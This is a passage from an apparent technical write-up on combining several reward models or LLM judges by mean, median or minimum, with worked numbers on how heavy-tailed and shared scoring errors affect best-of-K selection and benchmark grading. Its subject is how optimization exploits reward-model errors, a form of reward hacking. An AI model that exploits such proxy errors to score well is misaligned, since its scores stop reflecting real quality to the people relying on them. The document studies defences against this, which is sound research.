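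Their own method did beat each individual judge on two benchmarks, one on health and one on graduate-level science. It gives more weight to judges that assign higher probabilities to their grades, and it leaves answers out of the training update when the judges disagree strongly. Dropping disputed answers limits the damage from one extreme score, like the earlier rule that discards candidates whose scores have a large standard deviation. Neither step protects against an error that the judges share and make confidently.

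The median is more common where judges' scores are used only for grading, not for optimization. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation by language models, takes the median of three judges' scores. Using the mean instead would change the result for many of its 168,383 sets of three scores. In the two categories that depend most on professional judgment, the result would change by over 0.05 for more than half of the sets. For example, when two judges award 1 and the third awards 0, the median is 1 and the mean is 0.67. These differences can't be used to determine which aggregate is closer to the truth.

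### Why the differences are mostly small

Light-tailed errors would produce roughly the pattern in the best-of-K experiments. Suppose 64 candidates have standard normal true values, and five proxies score them with independent standard normal errors. The top-scoring candidate's true value averages 1.66 with one proxy, 2.14 with the mean of five, 2.07 with the median and about 2.0 with the minimum. The order is the same as for the largest models of Eisenstein and colleagues, and the gain from using five proxies instead of one is again larger than the gaps between aggregators.

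Independent heavy-tailed errors would produce very different results, even in a search this small. With five proxies and the errors of the standing example, the largest error among 64 candidates is typically about 10 for one proxy, 6 for the mean and 2.5 for the median, while the best true value averages 2.3. The median should therefore clearly beat the mean, but in these experiments it did slightly worse.

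This agrees with the light tails that Kwa and colleagues measured in single reward models, but it doesn't rule out rare extreme errors. An error that occurs once in 10,000 answers would almost never appear in a search through 64 answers. It would usually appear in a search through 12,500, but Coste and colleagues did not test the median at that scale.

Shared errors would also make the differences between aggregators small, since no aggregator reduces an error common to all the proxies. The near-tie is weak evidence about how heavy the tails are, because light-tailed errors and shared heavy-tailed errors can both produce it.

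Searches found no experiments with trimmed means or the median-of-means on reward-model ensembles, although some may exist. The closest work is by Zhu and colleagues, who applied the median-of-means to value estimates from past episodes with heavy-tailed rewards.

None of the experiments above compared aggregators when some proxies had heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues added a heavy-tailed error to a single reward, and the simulations by Afrin and Shihab used only Gaussian errors.

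The missing experiment would be simple to run with a gold reward model. One could add the errors from the running example to one of five proxies and choose among 10,000 answers. If the other four proxies had independent standard normal errors, the largest error among those answers would typically be about 58 for the mean and 2.3 for the median. Repeating the test with the same extreme error shared by two, three and then four proxies would show how quickly the median loses its advantage.
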